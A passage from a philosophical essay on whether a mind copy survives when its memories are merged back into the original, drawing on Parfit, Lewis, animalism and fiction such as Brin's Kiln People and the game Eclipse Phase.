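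Defenders of merging can agree that a merge is worthless in this case, since it was meant to preserve the copy's memories of the day, and the rewinding has already erased them. But they then have to say when the harm happens. If it happens at the rewinding, a drunken blackout is as bad as death, which nobody believes. If it happens later, when someone ends a copy identical to the original, the copy loses something other than its memories, perhaps its own future. In that case, a merge that uses half of each brain, as in AgentME's first example, might save the copy, while one that only transcribes memories might not.

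### What two people lose when they fuse

Parfit also imagines the fusion of two different people, whose bodies grow into one while they are unconscious. The person who wakes up can quasi-remember both lives, and no memories need disappear. Character is harder to combine. He suggests that compatible traits will coexist. If one person loves the architect Palladio and means to visit Venice, and the other loves the painter Giotto and means to visit Padua, the resulting person will have both tastes and both travel plans. Opposed traits of equal strength will cancel out, and where one is stronger, the other will weaken it. If someone who hates red hair and always votes Labour fused with someone who loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the resulting person would be indifferent to red hair and would be a floating voter.

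Parfit admits that it is less absurd to see fusion as death than to see division as death, because the person who remains after a fusion is not wholly like either of the two who went in, while both people after a division are just like the patient. He still gives two reasons not to call fusion death. Many people welcome treatments that change their character and desires, and only the very self-satisfied would think that such a change must kill them, so a fusion could be an improvement. People could also choose a partner for fusion as carefully as they choose a husband or wife, perhaps after a trial. He concludes that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, and that what matters in survival therefore comes in degrees. Karnofsky reacts similarly to a related case. If surgeons halved his brain and joined each half to part of someone else's, he would care about the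 two resulting people more than about strangers but less than about himself an hour from now.

In *A Response*, Parfit later agreed that fusion "raises many doubts" and said that was why he had done little more than glance at it. Many of these doubts are about fusing strangers. But Ana and her copy share the same politics and taste in painters, and after one day they have few differences that merging would cancel.

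On Tuesday Ana made up with her sister, while the copy stayed indoors with the letters and kept its old resentment. Under Parfit's rule, the resentment would weaken the new affection, and the merged mind would wake up only partly reconciled. This would be strange, because the copy never decided against forgiving the sister and had only missed the visit. A better rule would compare both minds with Ana as she was at 8:00 and, where only one of them had changed, keep the change.

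### When both have changed their minds

That rule doesn't cover cases where both have changed. Suppose a museum in another city writes on Tuesday afternoon to offer Ana a job, and both she and the copy see the message. Ana, at her sister's kitchen table, declines the offer, while the copy, delighted with its discovery, decides to accept.

If the two intentions are equally strong and cancel, the merged mind wakes up undecided but remembers the reasons on each side well. The copy's decision has not survived, but this need not make its ending any less like sleep. People often go to bed resolved to take a job and wake up with doubts, and nobody thinks that the person who made the resolution has died. The copy can reasonably ask that its reasons count as much as Ana's on Wednesday. It would have a complaint if the merge settled every conflict in her favour, because then its memories would return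 without influencing what she does.

Ana could not have prevented the conflict by assigning the options in advance. Parfit points out that someone torn between duty and desire cannot escape the dilemma by intending, before a division, that one resulting person will do their duty and the other will do what they want. The one assigned the duty would face the same dilemma. If Ana had already been torn about leaving, a merge would return the problem to one mind that had thought about it for two afternoons.

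Other people may not wait for that mind to decide. If Ana has sent her refusal and the copy has signed a contract, the museum has two answers from what is now one employee. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether a merged mind is bound by agreements that either mind made before the merge. They note a similar legal problem with dissociative identity disorder, where it is not entirely clear whether one personality's contract should bind the others. They also expect that some merged minds will discover deeper disagreements only after joining, and may want to split again. For example, two minds that both favour communism might find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They add that single minds are full of contradictory preferences too, so a conflict over one job is little evidence that the merge has failed.

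### A thousand copies a day

One merge a day would change Ana slowly. Forty years at sixteen waking hours a day come to about 233,600 hours. Merging a ten-hour copy every day for a year would add 3,650 hours, about 1.5 per cent of what she had lived through by the end of that year.

A thousand copies a day would add 10,000 hours every night. On the twenty-fourth day, the added hours would outnumber those of Ana's whole previous life. After a year they would total 3.65 million, or about 94 per cent of all her hours. Almost all of her life would then have been spent on letters, and only a tiny part on visits to her sister.

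For each copy, the merge may still be like sleep, because someone will wake up remembering its day. That memory may soon blur into a thousand similar ones, but most workdays blur together anyway. The copies also wouldn't bring in a foreign personality, since each of them was Ana that morning. The merge is a problem for Ana herself because, if feelings combine by strength, what she felt on her day off would be weighed against what a thousand copies felt at their desks.

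Over a year this could add up to a different person. Parfit imagines beings who reproduce by dividing. Each is as close to its immediate offspring as a person is to himself tomorrow, but as distant from its remote descendants as a person is from his great-great-grandson. After enough divisions, no direct connections of memory or ambition remain. Ana in December could be such a remote descendant of Ana in January, even though she woke up every morning as someone very like the person who had gone to bed.

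Moravec goes further and foresees people trading memories with one another. In the long run, he writes, they will remember mostly other people's experiences, and the idea of a separate self will become fuzzy. Sotala and Valpola likewise suggest that someone who merges with one other person may feel like both of them, and that the feeling of being anyone in particular may fade with each further merge. Moravec welcomes this. An original who doesn't welcome it could merge only selected hours of a copy's memories, as some characters do in fiction, but the copy would then lose the rest.

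### A merge that may not happen

The copy may not know at 17:59 whether a merge will follow. Suppose the machine runs at midnight and works half the time, and that a failure destroys the copy's memories of the day. On this view, whether the copy fell asleep or died at 18:00 depends on what happens six hours later, even though everything at 18:00 is the same in either case. This is no odder than ordinary sleep, since the person who took poison in Gustafsson's example falls asleep exactly like the person who took a sleeping pill.

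How much these odds should worry the copy depends on how bad erasure is. If erasure is no worse than forgetting a day, the copy faces an even chance of losing ten hours. If only a merge makes its ending like sleep, it may face an even chance of something like death. Ana's prospects at 7:59 were much better on either view. She could be sure that someone would wake up on Wednesday remembering at least the visit, so she risked losing only the memory of the letters. By the evening the copy can't take the same comfort, because it didn't make the visit.

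One machine might always bring back exactly five of a copy's ten hours, while another brings back all ten or none on a coin toss. Both save five hours on average, so a copy that cares only about hours remembered should have no preference between them, unless it minds which five hours it loses. But a copy that thinks of erasure as death should much prefer the first machine, since someone is then sure to wake up with part of its day, as people do after a night of heavy drinking. Someone who believes that only merging makes a copy's ending like sleep, but would be just as happy with the coin toss, probably does not think erasure is very like death.

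The copy's chances also depend on whether a failed merge can be repeated, which is possible if the computer keeps the copy's final state. If each attempt independently has an even chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 per cent after two attempts and over 99 per cent after seven. In Speaks's example of the two brain operations, the second operation created a risk of producing two people, because both could succeed. A second merge does not carry that risk, because it is attempted only if the first fails. Moravec draws similar comfort from backups and holds that a person is not dead until the last copy is gone. But the attempts may not be independent. If the first merge failed because Ana and the copy had grown too different, the second will probably fail for the same reason, and Ana goes on changing while the copy is in storage.

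## The view that even a merge does not save the copy

Suppose the merge works the first time and loses nothing. On the third view of Ana's case, the person who wakes up on Wednesday with the copy's memories and plans is still not the copy.

### Two people cannot both wake up as one

At noon on Tuesday, Ana is at her sister's and the copy is at a desk, and neither knows what the other is thinking. On Wednesday there is only the merged mind. The argument is short:

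1. At noon, Ana and the copy are two different people.
2. If Ana is the merged mind and the copy is also the merged mind, then Ana is the copy.
3. So Ana and the copy cannot both be the merged mind.

Step 2 needs only the rule that two things identical to a third are identical to each other. "Identical" here means one and the same, not exactly alike. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), illustrates the difference with two white billiard balls. They are exactly alike but are still two balls, and if he paints one red, it looks different but is still the same ball. In the same way, Ana can change overnight and still be Ana, and the merged mind can be very like the copy without being the copy.

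Someone could reject step 1 by claiming that the two people who result from a division are really one person with two bodies and a divided mind, an idea Parfit recalls having considered and rejected in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976). If so, nobody ends at 18:00, because there was only ever one person. This view is natural for the exam-taker who divides his mind for ten minutes, but harder to apply to Ana, since the same person would have turned down the museum's job and accepted it on the same afternoon without noticing a conflict.

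*Impersonal Identity* considers a body that divides and whose pieces later go back together just as they were. Neither piece is identical to the first body, but treating the division like an incineration would be an exaggeration. The essay concludes that something can survive without identity. Ana's Tuesday also involves a division and a reunion, though with new memories picked up in between, so step 3 may be true without being bad for the copy.

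### Why the copy would be the one that ends

On this argument, the merged mind could be Ana, the copy or neither. Most people would guess Ana, and animalism supports that guess if she has an ordinary human body. Animalism, which the philosopher Eric Olson defends in *To be human is to be animal*, is the view that people are fundamentally biological organisms. An organism stays alive overnight whatever it has learned. The merge changes what Ana's brain holds, as a day of study would, but the same animal wakes up, and the copy was never that animal.

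People who expect to move into computers rely on a different idea, which Olson describes before disputing it. They hold that the mental properties of the person in the computer would resemble yours and be caused by them, much as your mental properties today resemble and are caused by yesterday's. *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022) questions whether a human being could literally move to a computer merely by transferring information. A merge sends information the other way. If a transfer cannot move Ana out of her body, it is hard to see how one could move the copy into it.

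But if Ana is an em, neither she nor the copy is an animal, so animalism cannot settle which of them ends. Changing the timing gives an argument that also applies to ems. Suppose the machine writes the copy's memories into Ana at 18:00 but lets the copy run for five more minutes. At 18:03 Ana already remembers the letters, and the copy is still at its desk watching the clock, so it has not moved into Ana. Ending the copy at 18:00 could hardly have moved it either, since the machine does the same thing to Ana in both cases. Parfit similarly notes that people who believe a traveller wakes up on Mars when the scanner destroys him may doubt this when they consider a scanner that leaves him alive. A defender of merging can reply that the late copy would lose only five minutes, but this assumes that losing five minutes is like forgetting them, which is the first view's claim about the whole day.

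A theory based on continuity of experience, like the one Gustafsson prefers, also seems to count against the copy's survival. The copy's stream of experience stops at 18:00, while Ana's continues through supper. But streams also seem to stop in dreamless sleep, so the theory needs something else to explain how a person survives the gap, and the brain is the obvious candidate. Parfit compares getting a whole new body around one's old brain to getting a new heart or new lungs. For an em, the nearest equivalent of the brain is the physical process that runs it.

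*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) develops a theory of this kind for machine consciousness. It sets four conditions for identifying which physical process in a computer, if any, could be the one having experiences. The process's later states must come from its earlier ones through an unbroken physical chain. The process must choose between alternatives itself, and its choices must affect how it chooses later. Finally, the effects of its choices must stay within the same chain, so that no other process can take them over.

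On this theory, a duplicate can have the same information as a process without being its continuation. Pausing a process or moving it between machines need not break the chain, but stopping it and starting another solely from a saved record does. So Ana's copy, which a machine built from a record at 8:00, would be a new candidate for having experiences. Its chain would stop at 18:00, while Ana's would continue with information about the copy's day added.

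Khadangi also ran twelve trials with four language models, each time shutting down a running process and starting a new one from its saved state. The new process reproduced the original computation exactly. Khadangi takes this as a concrete case in which something is copied but not continued. It is equally a case in which nothing measurable was lost, and the new process counts as new only under the theory's rules. The experiment does not test the link between such chains and experience, which Khadangi offers as a conjecture. The theory also implies that if Ana's computer shuts down every night and starts a new process from a file each morning, she ends every night, whether or not she merges with anyone.

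The remaining reason is that quasi-memories can come from someone else. Nobody thinks that Paul lives on in Jane because she seems to remember Venice. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains join at the thalamus. Each can report what the other's eyes see, and Krista reacts when Tatiana eats certain foods that Krista dislikes. Experiments cannot show directly that the twins share experiences. If the twins do share them, two people can have the same experience from the inside and still be two people, and Ana could likewise remember the copy's afternoon without being the copy.

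But Paul gave Jane only a few memories, while the merged mind has all the copy's memories, going back to childhood, along with its training and plans. It could equally be Ana with a day of letters added or the copy with a visit added.

### When nothing marks out the original

Suppose the merge treats Ana's Tuesday and the copy's alike, keeping ten hours of memories from each and giving equal weight to their decisions where they conflict. The merged mind then has the same psychological relation to the copy at 18:00 as to Ana at 18:00. If only one of them ends, the reason must be the body or the hardware.

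That reason is easy to remove if Ana and the copy are both ems, because technicians could write the merged mind onto a third computer and wipe the other two. As with Parfit's divided patient, nothing would then make the merged mind Ana rather than the copy. It cannot be both, so if survival requires identity, both have ended. Anyone who finds that absurd, given how little has been lost, should say that neither has ended in any sense worth worrying about. Either way, the merge does not save Ana while ending the copy.

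If the technicians use one of the two old computers instead, the hardware can break the tie. Suppose they toss a coin and put the merged mind on Ana's machine if it lands heads, which ends the copy, or on the copy's machine if it lands tails, which ends Ana. This result is strange because the person who wakes up has the same memories and the same doubts about the museum in both cases.

Parfit argues against giving so much weight to a fact like this. He imagines that all his brain cells have a fatal defect and that surgeons can replace them with healthy replicas, either in a hundred small operations or by removing all the old cells before inserting the new ones. If survival requires the same brain, the first method saves him and the second kills him, although the same new cells end up in the same places. Parfit doubts that the order of removing and inserting could matter that much. As Parfit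 reports, the philosopher Mark Johnston replies that a trivial fact can matter because of what it amounts to. On this view, the order would matter because it determines whether the patient lives, and the choice of computer would matter to the copy for the same reason. Parfit objects that this treats language as more important than reality. Whether he is right depends on whether the copy's ending is anything more than a matter of which machine ran which program and who remembers what.

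An animalist avoids this trouble if Ana is flesh and blood, because a living body is a better basis than a coin toss for deciding which one is Ana. The case against the copy's survival is therefore strongest when the original is a biological human and weakest when both are ems.

An unequal merge can also break the tie between Ana and her copy. If the machine settles every conflict in Ana's favour, the merged mind is clearly more like her than like the copy. But the closer the merge comes to weighting them equally, the less sure Ana can be that she will be the one who wakes up.

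Zohny and Savulescu also treat both people alike when they consider a couple who merge completely through a brain-to-brain link. If the merge is sudden, it may break so many direct psychological connections that each person's identity undergoes a kind of death and a new, merged identity replaces both. If it is gradual, both may keep enough connections to carry on. Existing links are far from a merge. In a 2019 experiment they describe, two people sent a third their decisions about rotating blocks in a game like Tetris, through magnetic stimulation of the brain. For Ana and the copy, speed should make little difference, because even a sudden merge would leave nearly all of each one's connections intact, though a sudden merge after thirty years apart might end them both.

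### Lewis's overlapping people

The philosopher David Lewis found a way for both to survive. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), he treats a person as a series of stages, each a short stretch of a life. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, explains that two stages are linked when one is accessible to the other in memory and has some control over it through intention. A person is then a collection of stages in which every stage is linked to every other and to which no further stage could be added. (Gilmore thinks the definition fails when one person is part of a much larger person, but his repair does not affect ordinary cases of division and fusion.)

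Ana's life before 8:00 is linked to both Tuesdays, and after a merge both Tuesdays are linked to Wednesday. The two Tuesdays are not linked to each other, since neither Ana nor the copy can remember the other's day. No single person can include both, so the definition yields two people:

| | Before 8:00 | Tuesday | From Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Shared stages | Visits her sister | Shared stages |
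| Second person | Shared stages | Reads the letters | Shared stages |

The two people are like roads that run together, separate around a hill and then rejoin. Both continue into Wednesday, and step 3 of the identity argument does not rule this out, because they share Wednesday's stages without being the same person. Lewis allows people who share their present stage to be counted as one for everyday purposes, so on his view Ana's sister could still lay one place at breakfast.

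Under erasure, the second person's series stops at 18:00. Oddly, she dies in middle age rather than at ten hours old, because she shared Ana's childhood.

Parfit's objection to Lewis concerns what people want before a division. Suppose two people share their early stages, then separate, and one dies soon afterward while the other lives for years. Lewis says that what matters is being linked to later stages, and the shared early stages are linked to the long life. But that life belongs to the other person, so Parfit asks, "Isn't this the wrong person?"

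Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answers that a stage shared by two people does the thinking for both, so it cannot want one to survive rather than the other. It can want at least one of them to survive, which Lewis calls the weak desire, or want both to survive, which he calls the strong desire. He takes an example from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which people have their minds recorded from time to time and, after a fatal accident, the latest recording goes into a new body. Anyone who would be content with this arrangement mainly has the weak desire.

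At 7:59 on Tuesday, a plan to erase the copy satisfies only the weak desire, while a plan to merge satisfies both. By 17:59 the copy does its own thinking and can simply want to survive. Erasure frustrates that desire, and Ana's survival does not satisfy it, because she is now the wrong person in Parfit's sense. After a merge, Wednesday belongs to the copy's own series, so this objection does not apply, at least if nobody copies Ana again. Lewis's account therefore supports the second view rather than the third, because merging allows the copy to wake up.

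Accepting this has implausible consequences, starting with how many people there are. Parfit compares Lewis's account to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. He wrote this before the two reunited in 1990, and by the same reasoning there would still be two Germanies today, sharing all their territory. On Lewis's account, whether one person or two went to school as Ana likewise depends on whether somebody switches on a machine decades later.

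The merged mind would also have trouble describing its Tuesday. "I visited my sister and I read the letters" is false of both of the people who merged, since one never saw the letters and the other never made the visit. The merged mind would have to say "we", though it remembers both afternoons as its own.

The number of people also grows quickly. If Ana copies herself and merges every day, each series can pass through either the original's day or the copy's, and can switch between them from one day to the next. Ten days give 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, different people. Thirty days give more than a billion, all of whom share the same experiences after each merge.

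This matters to anyone who adds up happiness person by person. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* describes six people sharing a pie cut into six slices. A person's first slice is worth 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice is worth half as much as the one before. One of the six will divide into a hundred people next week, so on an account like Lewis's, a hundred people are already present where we see one. If they get the whole pie instead of one slice, the other five guests lose 160 units in all, but each of the hundred gains 31, for a total of 3,100. Someone who wants the greatest total happiness has to give them the whole pie, and Ana could demand the same because she has ten merges planned. Counting happiness by stages instead of by people would avoid this, but only by giving up the idea that each person's welfare counts separately.

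Some philosophers also deny that stages exist. Lewis replies that a world made of brief stages, one following another, could match the actual world in every local quality and causal relation. He thinks such a world would be exactly like ours, so ours must contain stages too. A sceptic can deny that worlds that match in those respects must be exactly alike. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* points out that people could overlap even without stages, if two people can share all their parts at a given time.

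### Parfit's reply that identity is not what matters

Parfit can accept the whole argument that the copy is not the merged mind and still deny that this is bad for the copy. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he points out that the divided patient would have survived if surgeons had transplanted only one half of his brain and destroyed the other. The patient's relation to each of the two resulting people is the same as it would have been to that single survivor, so Parfit thinks nothing is missing from it.

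A similar comparison works for merging. Suppose Ana dies in an accident on Tuesday afternoon, and that night technicians load the copy's final state into her computer. Anyone who thinks psychological continuity is enough for survival will say that the copy wakes up there on Wednesday. Now suppose Ana lives, and the merge adds her memories of the day to that state. The copy's psychological connection to the person who wakes is much the same as before, except that this person also remembers a visit Ana's copy did not experience. If the copy survived in the first case but not in the second, then adding Ana's memories must have killed it.

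Parfit imagines a community where every child is born a twin and suffers if the other twin dies. One year some mothers have triplets. These mothers would be silly to grieve that their children have no twins, because each child has two siblings, and what mattered was having at least one. Similarly, the only reason the copy cannot be called the same person as the merged mind is that Ana has an equal claim.

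The comparison is a little weaker for merging than for division. After Parfit's division, each person is just like a sole survivor, but the merged mind may have lost half of the copy's resentment and all of its certainty about the museum job. Those losses are real, though small after one day.

Someone who avoids the problem this way also has to change their mind about ordinary lives. Psychological connections weaken over the years, and Parfit concludes that if these connections are what matter, it cannot be irrational to care less about one's distant future. A young person who neglects to save for old age could admit that the pensioner will be the same person but reply that this is irrelevant.

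The copy would also have to stop asking whether it will wake up. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit distinguishes two questions about pain. A patient who asks a doctor whether a treatment will hurt does not know what will happen. A traveller who is always seasick on the Channel knows how the crossing will feel, so if he asks whether the feeling counts as pain, he is asking about a word. On Parfit's view, a copy that knows what the machine will do at 18:00 is like the traveller, and is only asking whether to call the result "waking up". People who think that even a merge does not save the copy believe that, like the patient, it still does not know what will happen.

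## Copies that report back in fiction

Several stories take the point of view of a copy that does not know whether it will wake up. Writers can use fiction to work out how people might behave if merging were easy and optional. The arguments about Ana have mostly skipped this question by assuming that she wants the merge. Fiction can't show that a merge would save a copy, or that anyone could perform one, because an author can stipulate both.

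The most detailed case is Brin's detective novel *Kiln People* (2002), in which people imprint their minds on clay bodies called dittos or golems. A ditto wakes with all its original's memories, lasts about a day and then falls apart. If it gets home in time, a machine can merge its memories into the original, which the novel calls "inloading". According to TV Tropes' *Kiln People*, inloading also works if somebody puts the ditto's head on ice quickly enough. The hero, a private detective named Albert Morris, sends out several dittos a day and keeps his real body out of danger.

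Brin explains copying and merging by supposing that a mind is a "Standing Wave" that can pass from brain to clay and back. Finney (2002), reviewing the book on a mailing list, calls the idea absurd because a brain has dozens of specialised regions and no single wave could carry what they do. The novel is therefore no evidence that merging is possible, but it is interesting for what people do once they can merge.

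### The prospect of getting home

In the first chapter, reprinted on Worlds Without End's *Kiln People* page, one of Morris's cheap green dittos is running from a gang with an hour or two left before it expires. To stay calm, it thinks about coffee and muffins, which it might enjoy again if it survives the night. One inner voice promises that "I" will definitely have them again, even if this body is lost. Another answers, "But that won't be me. Not exactly." A few minutes later some young men stop the ditto, and it thinks that the incident will cost "me", then changes this to "my maker". It thinks the right word depends on whether it gets home in the next hour.

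The first voice could belong to one of Hanson's ems. The thought about the cost is closer to the view that only a merge makes a copy's ending like sleep, because the ditto expects a later event to settle whether it was Morris all along. The ditto never works out which view it believes. It calls the matter an old quandary and goes back to trying hard to save its life, even though it is supposed to be disposable.

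Other dittos' moods also depend on whether they expect to inload. According to Tropedia's *Kiln People*, most of Morris's dittos are content because they regard inloading as a kind of afterlife. Dittos that know they won't rejoin their originals tend to despair, and volunteers run a Temple of the Ditsenfranchised to comfort them. People also make dittos that fight each other to the death for sport. TenEyck (2003) remarks in *Kiln People, David Brin* that these fighters have nothing to lose as long as they can be reasonably sure of inloading.

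Some dittos need a temple when they miss the merge, which suggests that they see erasure as worse than forgetting a day. But many other dittos in the novel do not despair. Finney reports that most factory workers make a ditto in the morning and send it to work, and that it ends with the shift because the original sees no point in remembering the same dull day thousands of times. These dittos know they won't be remembered and do not mind.

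*Kil'n People, by David Brin* (2003), a largely favourable blog review, found the golems' attitude to their ending "almost implausibly breezy", since they get no afterlife unless they do something interesting enough for the original to want the memory. Finney found the attitude unbelievable and disturbing. He saw hints that the fatalism might be built into the golem mind, but thought this only moved the responsibility to the maker, who would be creating a conscious being with a built-in wish to work for him and then kill itself. Calm built into a copy, like the calm of Hanson's selected ems, is poor evidence that the copy has nothing to fear.

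In *RE: David Brin's Kiln People*, Corbin (2002) replied that the dittos' calm did not surprise him. He expects that after a few generations of taking physics seriously, people will accept that their duplicates are themselves, and that a ditto's death is physically much like the erasure of a day. He thinks they will never be able to anticipate being the duplicate in the next room, but will learn to distrust that kind of anticipation. This is close to Parfit's position, but Parfit admitted he could sustain the belief only for a while. Corbin agreed with Finney, though, that Brin gives no satisfactory reason why dittos would tolerate bad treatment.

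In the Slashdot discussion of Dante's *Kiln People* review (2003), a reader asked whether you would step into the imprinting machine knowing there was a 50-50 chance of waking up as the clay person, with a day's hard labour ahead and then death. The worker can answer, as Ana could at 7:59, that somebody with his memories is certain to be at home that evening. The reader's odds make sense only if there is a fact about which of the two the worker will be, and Parfit denies that there is. But the worker who wakes up in clay will find it hard to stop seeing his situation as the reader described it.

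### When the original can refuse

Inloading is optional, and the original usually makes the choice. Most people in the novel refuse to inload if they suspect the ditto had a bad time. Morris, the narrator, compares this to making a bad day go away. Boredom is another reason to refuse. Horton (2024), in *Kiln People, by David Brin*, notes that most of the cheap golems who do society's menial work never pass on their memories.

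The right to refuse affects how people treat dittos during the day. One reader on Slashdot could not see why people in the book shoot and spit at dittos. He thought they ought to behave better, since real people would end up remembering the abuse. Another reader answered that the dittos who suffer the worst treatment are those who never get home or whose originals won't have them back, "so there's no incentive to be nice". The more someone hurts a ditto, the less likely anyone is to remember being hurt, which gives people even less reason to hold back. The young men in the square understand this, and one of them jeers at the green for hoping for an afterlife and asks who would want it back in that state.

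The law does little to protect dittos. Destroying one is a civil offence against its owner's property, and when the green threatens legal trouble, one of the men says he can afford the fine and might as well enjoy himself. Stoddard (2002), in *Kiln People*, suggests that dittos need rights less than they seem to, because an original may upload their memories at the end of the day, and a ditto can be seen as a part of a person sent out on an errand. But the possibility of an upload gives little protection when the owner can refuse it, and the dittos most in need of rights are those whose owners have most reason to refuse.

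How much a refusal harms the ditto depends on which view of copies is right. If erasure is no worse than forgetting a day, the owner has thrown away some memories, and the ditto might agree that they were not worth keeping. If even a merge doesn't save the ditto, the refusal takes nothing from it. But if a copy's ending is like sleep only when its memories are merged, the owner decides every evening whether someone falls asleep or dies, based on whether the day was pleasant or useful to him.

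Ana could do the same. She would have a reason to merge with a copy that found out who wrote the letters, but if it read for ten hours and found nothing, she might glance at a one-line report and skip the merge, even though the copy had worked just as hard and agreed to the same terms. Copies in this position would soon learn to make their days sound attractive. Owners in the novel act on suspicion, before they have the ditto's memories, so a ditto that has had a terrible afternoon has a reason to hide it until the merge is done.

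Morris disagrees with the custom. "I figure if you make a creature, you're responsible for it," he says, and he has inloaded the memories of dittos that were shot, crushed and drowned. Refusing would spare only him, since the ditto has already been through it. His policy is hard on him, because he ends up remembering his own drowning, and someone who thinks of erasure as forgetting would say that he suffers for nothing. If that person is wrong, Morris is one of the few owners in the book whose dittos can count on them.

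A promise made before the copying would do the same for Ana's copy. At 7:59 she has good reason to choose fair terms, because someone with her memories will be on each side of the bargain. By 18:00, only the one who spent the day at her sister's can break the promise.

A ditto can also choose not to inload, as TenEyck points out, but it then gives up its only way of lasting past the evening, while an owner who refuses loses a day's memories. One of Morris's dittos considers refusing for a client's sake. It realises that another Morris may be working for the other side, and that a conflict of interest arises only if both report back, so it takes the job under a seal of confidentiality that keeps the details even from Morris.

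Morris also prepares for dittos that can't get home by ordering clay bodies with voice recorders and a compulsion to describe everything that happens. The recordings, which TV Tropes calls "precise and dry", report what happened without merging the ditto's memories into Morris's. They preserve the ditto's findings without saving the ditto, and Morris doesn't seem to think otherwise.

### A copy that stops obeying, and an original that fills up

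On Tuesday, the first full day of the story, Morris makes a green ditto to do the chores, but it decides that it is a faulty copy and owes him nothing, and goes to the beach instead. The slang for such a ditto is a "frankie", after Frankenstein. According to TV Tropes, a frankie can result when the original is distracted or upset during imprinting. Some are shambling monsters, but this one is a reasonable person with Morris's memories that has stopped thinking of his errands as its own.

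In Brin's story, the copying process makes the frankie different from Morris from its first minute, whereas Ana's copy would have to become that different over the day. Either way, the case shows that an ordinary ditto cleans the bathroom because it expects to be the man with the clean bathroom. Without that expectation, it would be spending the only day of its life doing unpaid housework for someone else.

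The frankie still has a longer future than any of the obedient dittos. Late in the book, Morris's mind drifts towards another plane of existence, leaving his body close to a coma. He agrees to let the frankie load its mind into the body, and it takes over his life and his relationship with his girlfriend, Clara. The frankie's mind replaces Morris's, which does not return to the body. Brin presents this as a golem becoming a real person. An animalist would have to say that Albert Morris, the same living organism, wakes up with the clay copy's mind. The ending is happy mainly because Morris has another plane of existence to go to, which originals generally do not.

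Returning a copy's memories to the right brain may not be enough, either. Ritu Maharal, who hires Morris, has a second personality called Beta, a master criminal. Her dittos wake up as Beta, and when they inload into her brain, Beta acquires the memories and she learns nothing. The merge works well for Beta's dittos, but for Ritu it is an erasure inside her own head. The case is extravagant, but it shows that putting memories into a brain is different from having a particular person remember them, a distinction that the phrase "merging into the original" obscures.

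Beta's dittos at least have a brain to go back to. A ditto whose original dies before it does is a "ghost". Paper Frigate (2005) explains that a ghost can't imprint itself on a fresh blank or load its memories into anyone else. Brin stipulates this limit, and it gives the owner complete power over whether a ditto's memories are kept, because no one else can take them in if the owner refuses.

Queen Irene has the opposite problem. She stays in one place and sends out dozens of dittos at a time to live her life for her. In the novel, a brain can hold a few hundred years of memories, enough for nearly everyone, but at three dozen dittos a day she would fill three centuries in about eight years. When she has almost run out of room, she hires a euthanasia company to broadcast her Standing Wave into deep space, hoping her consciousness will imprint itself there. It doesn't seem to work. Brin invented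 the size of the limit, but any limit would give an original a reason to refuse memories of pleasant and useful days as well as bad ones, and the copies who lived those days could not have prevented it.

### Incomplete copies

One way to lower the stakes is to send out less than a whole person. The characters in Greg Bear's *Eon* (1985) and its sequel *Eternity* use "partials", incomplete recordings of their own personalities, which they reabsorb after a task. Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Superhumanity* (2014) describes how Olmy, a man in the sequel, loads the mind of a captured alien, a Jart, into one of his memory implants. He sends in a partial to investigate it and report back, and sets up defences in case the alien tries to contaminate or sabotage him.

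Those defences suggest a better reason for refusing a merge than a dull or painful day. Anything that has changed a copy's mind will arrive with its memories, and an original who has taken it in can't judge it from outside. Olmy may be wise to prefer a report. It is hard to say how much the partial loses without a merge, because that depends on what he left out when he made it. If it has no plans beyond its task, he has avoided part of the problem, but most of the problem remains if it has enough of him to be afraid of the Jart.

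### Rules for merging late

The role-playing game *Eclipse Phase* (2009) is set in a future where people routinely copy their minds. It needs rules for merging because players will try it. The rulebook, by Blumenstein, Boyle and colleagues, makes the outcome depend on how long the two minds have been apart. The table gives the results for a technician who has about an even chance of success before any bonus or penalty. Stress points measure psychological damage.

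| Time apart | Chance of success | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 80% | All memories, no stress | All memories, 0–4 stress points |
| 1–4 hours | 70% | All memories, no stress | All memories, 0–5 points |
| 4–12 hours | 60% | All memories, 1 point | Minor memory loss, 1–5 points |
| 12 hours–1 day | 50% | All memories, 2 points | Moderate memory loss, 3–7 points |
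| 1–3 days | 40% | All memories, 3 points | Major memory loss, 3–12 points |
| 3 days–1 week | 30% | All memories, 4 points | Major memory loss, 5–14 points |
| Over 1 week | 20% | Minor memory loss, 5 points | Severe memory loss, 7–16 points |

In the game, even a failed merge leaves one mind, which therapy can help to repair. After ten hours, Ana's copy would risk losing a few memories but would not face the all-or-nothing coin toss. The numbers are meant to make a good game and shouldn't be read as a forecast. The assumption behind them, that merging gets harder as minds drift apart, deserves to be taken more seriously. If it is right, an original who puts off the decision makes merging harder by waiting.

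In babayaga's forum thread *What's lost in merging?*, a player asks whether someone who merges with a two-week-old copy risks only the copy's memories or her own as well. The game's rules leave this unclear. If her own memories are at risk, she has a reason to refuse the merge regardless of what the copy's two weeks were like.

Another player in the thread shows that clock time is a poor measure of divergence. Suppose two copies of one man live apart for decades, one as a surgeon and the other as a soldier. Each makes a fresh copy of himself, and the two fresh copies merge badly. The result is only minutes old, so under the rules the surgeon and the soldier can now each merge with it as easily as if they had parted that morning, even though they still differ by decades of experience. A third player thinks that such a merge must be impossible, because two people with such different careers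 have no common structure left to join. The table should be based on how much has changed, which elapsed time indicates only roughly.

Copies in the game can also lose interest in merging. According to the second edition rules in Eclipse Phase's *Forking & Merging*, merging appeals less to full copies as time passes, and some leave to live their own lives. Reduced copies know they are incomplete and are less likely to leave. Whether a copy may leave depends on where it is. One government treats copies as property and limits full ones to 48 hours, while most of the anarchist settlements treat a full copy as a separate person. Some places require copies to carry software that erases them when their legal time is up, regardless of what the copy or the original wants.

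A short story at the front of the rulebook describes missing memories from the survivor's point of view. Sava, an agent for a secret organisation, wakes in a new body and learns that the last backup is two weeks old. An earlier Sava lived through those weeks and died on a mission. The organisation either failed to recover the memories or decided that Sava shouldn't have them. Sava wonders whether the missing time included falling in love or saving a life, then tries thinking that it was a miserable fortnight and best forgotten, but this doesn't help: "I don't feel whole without them."

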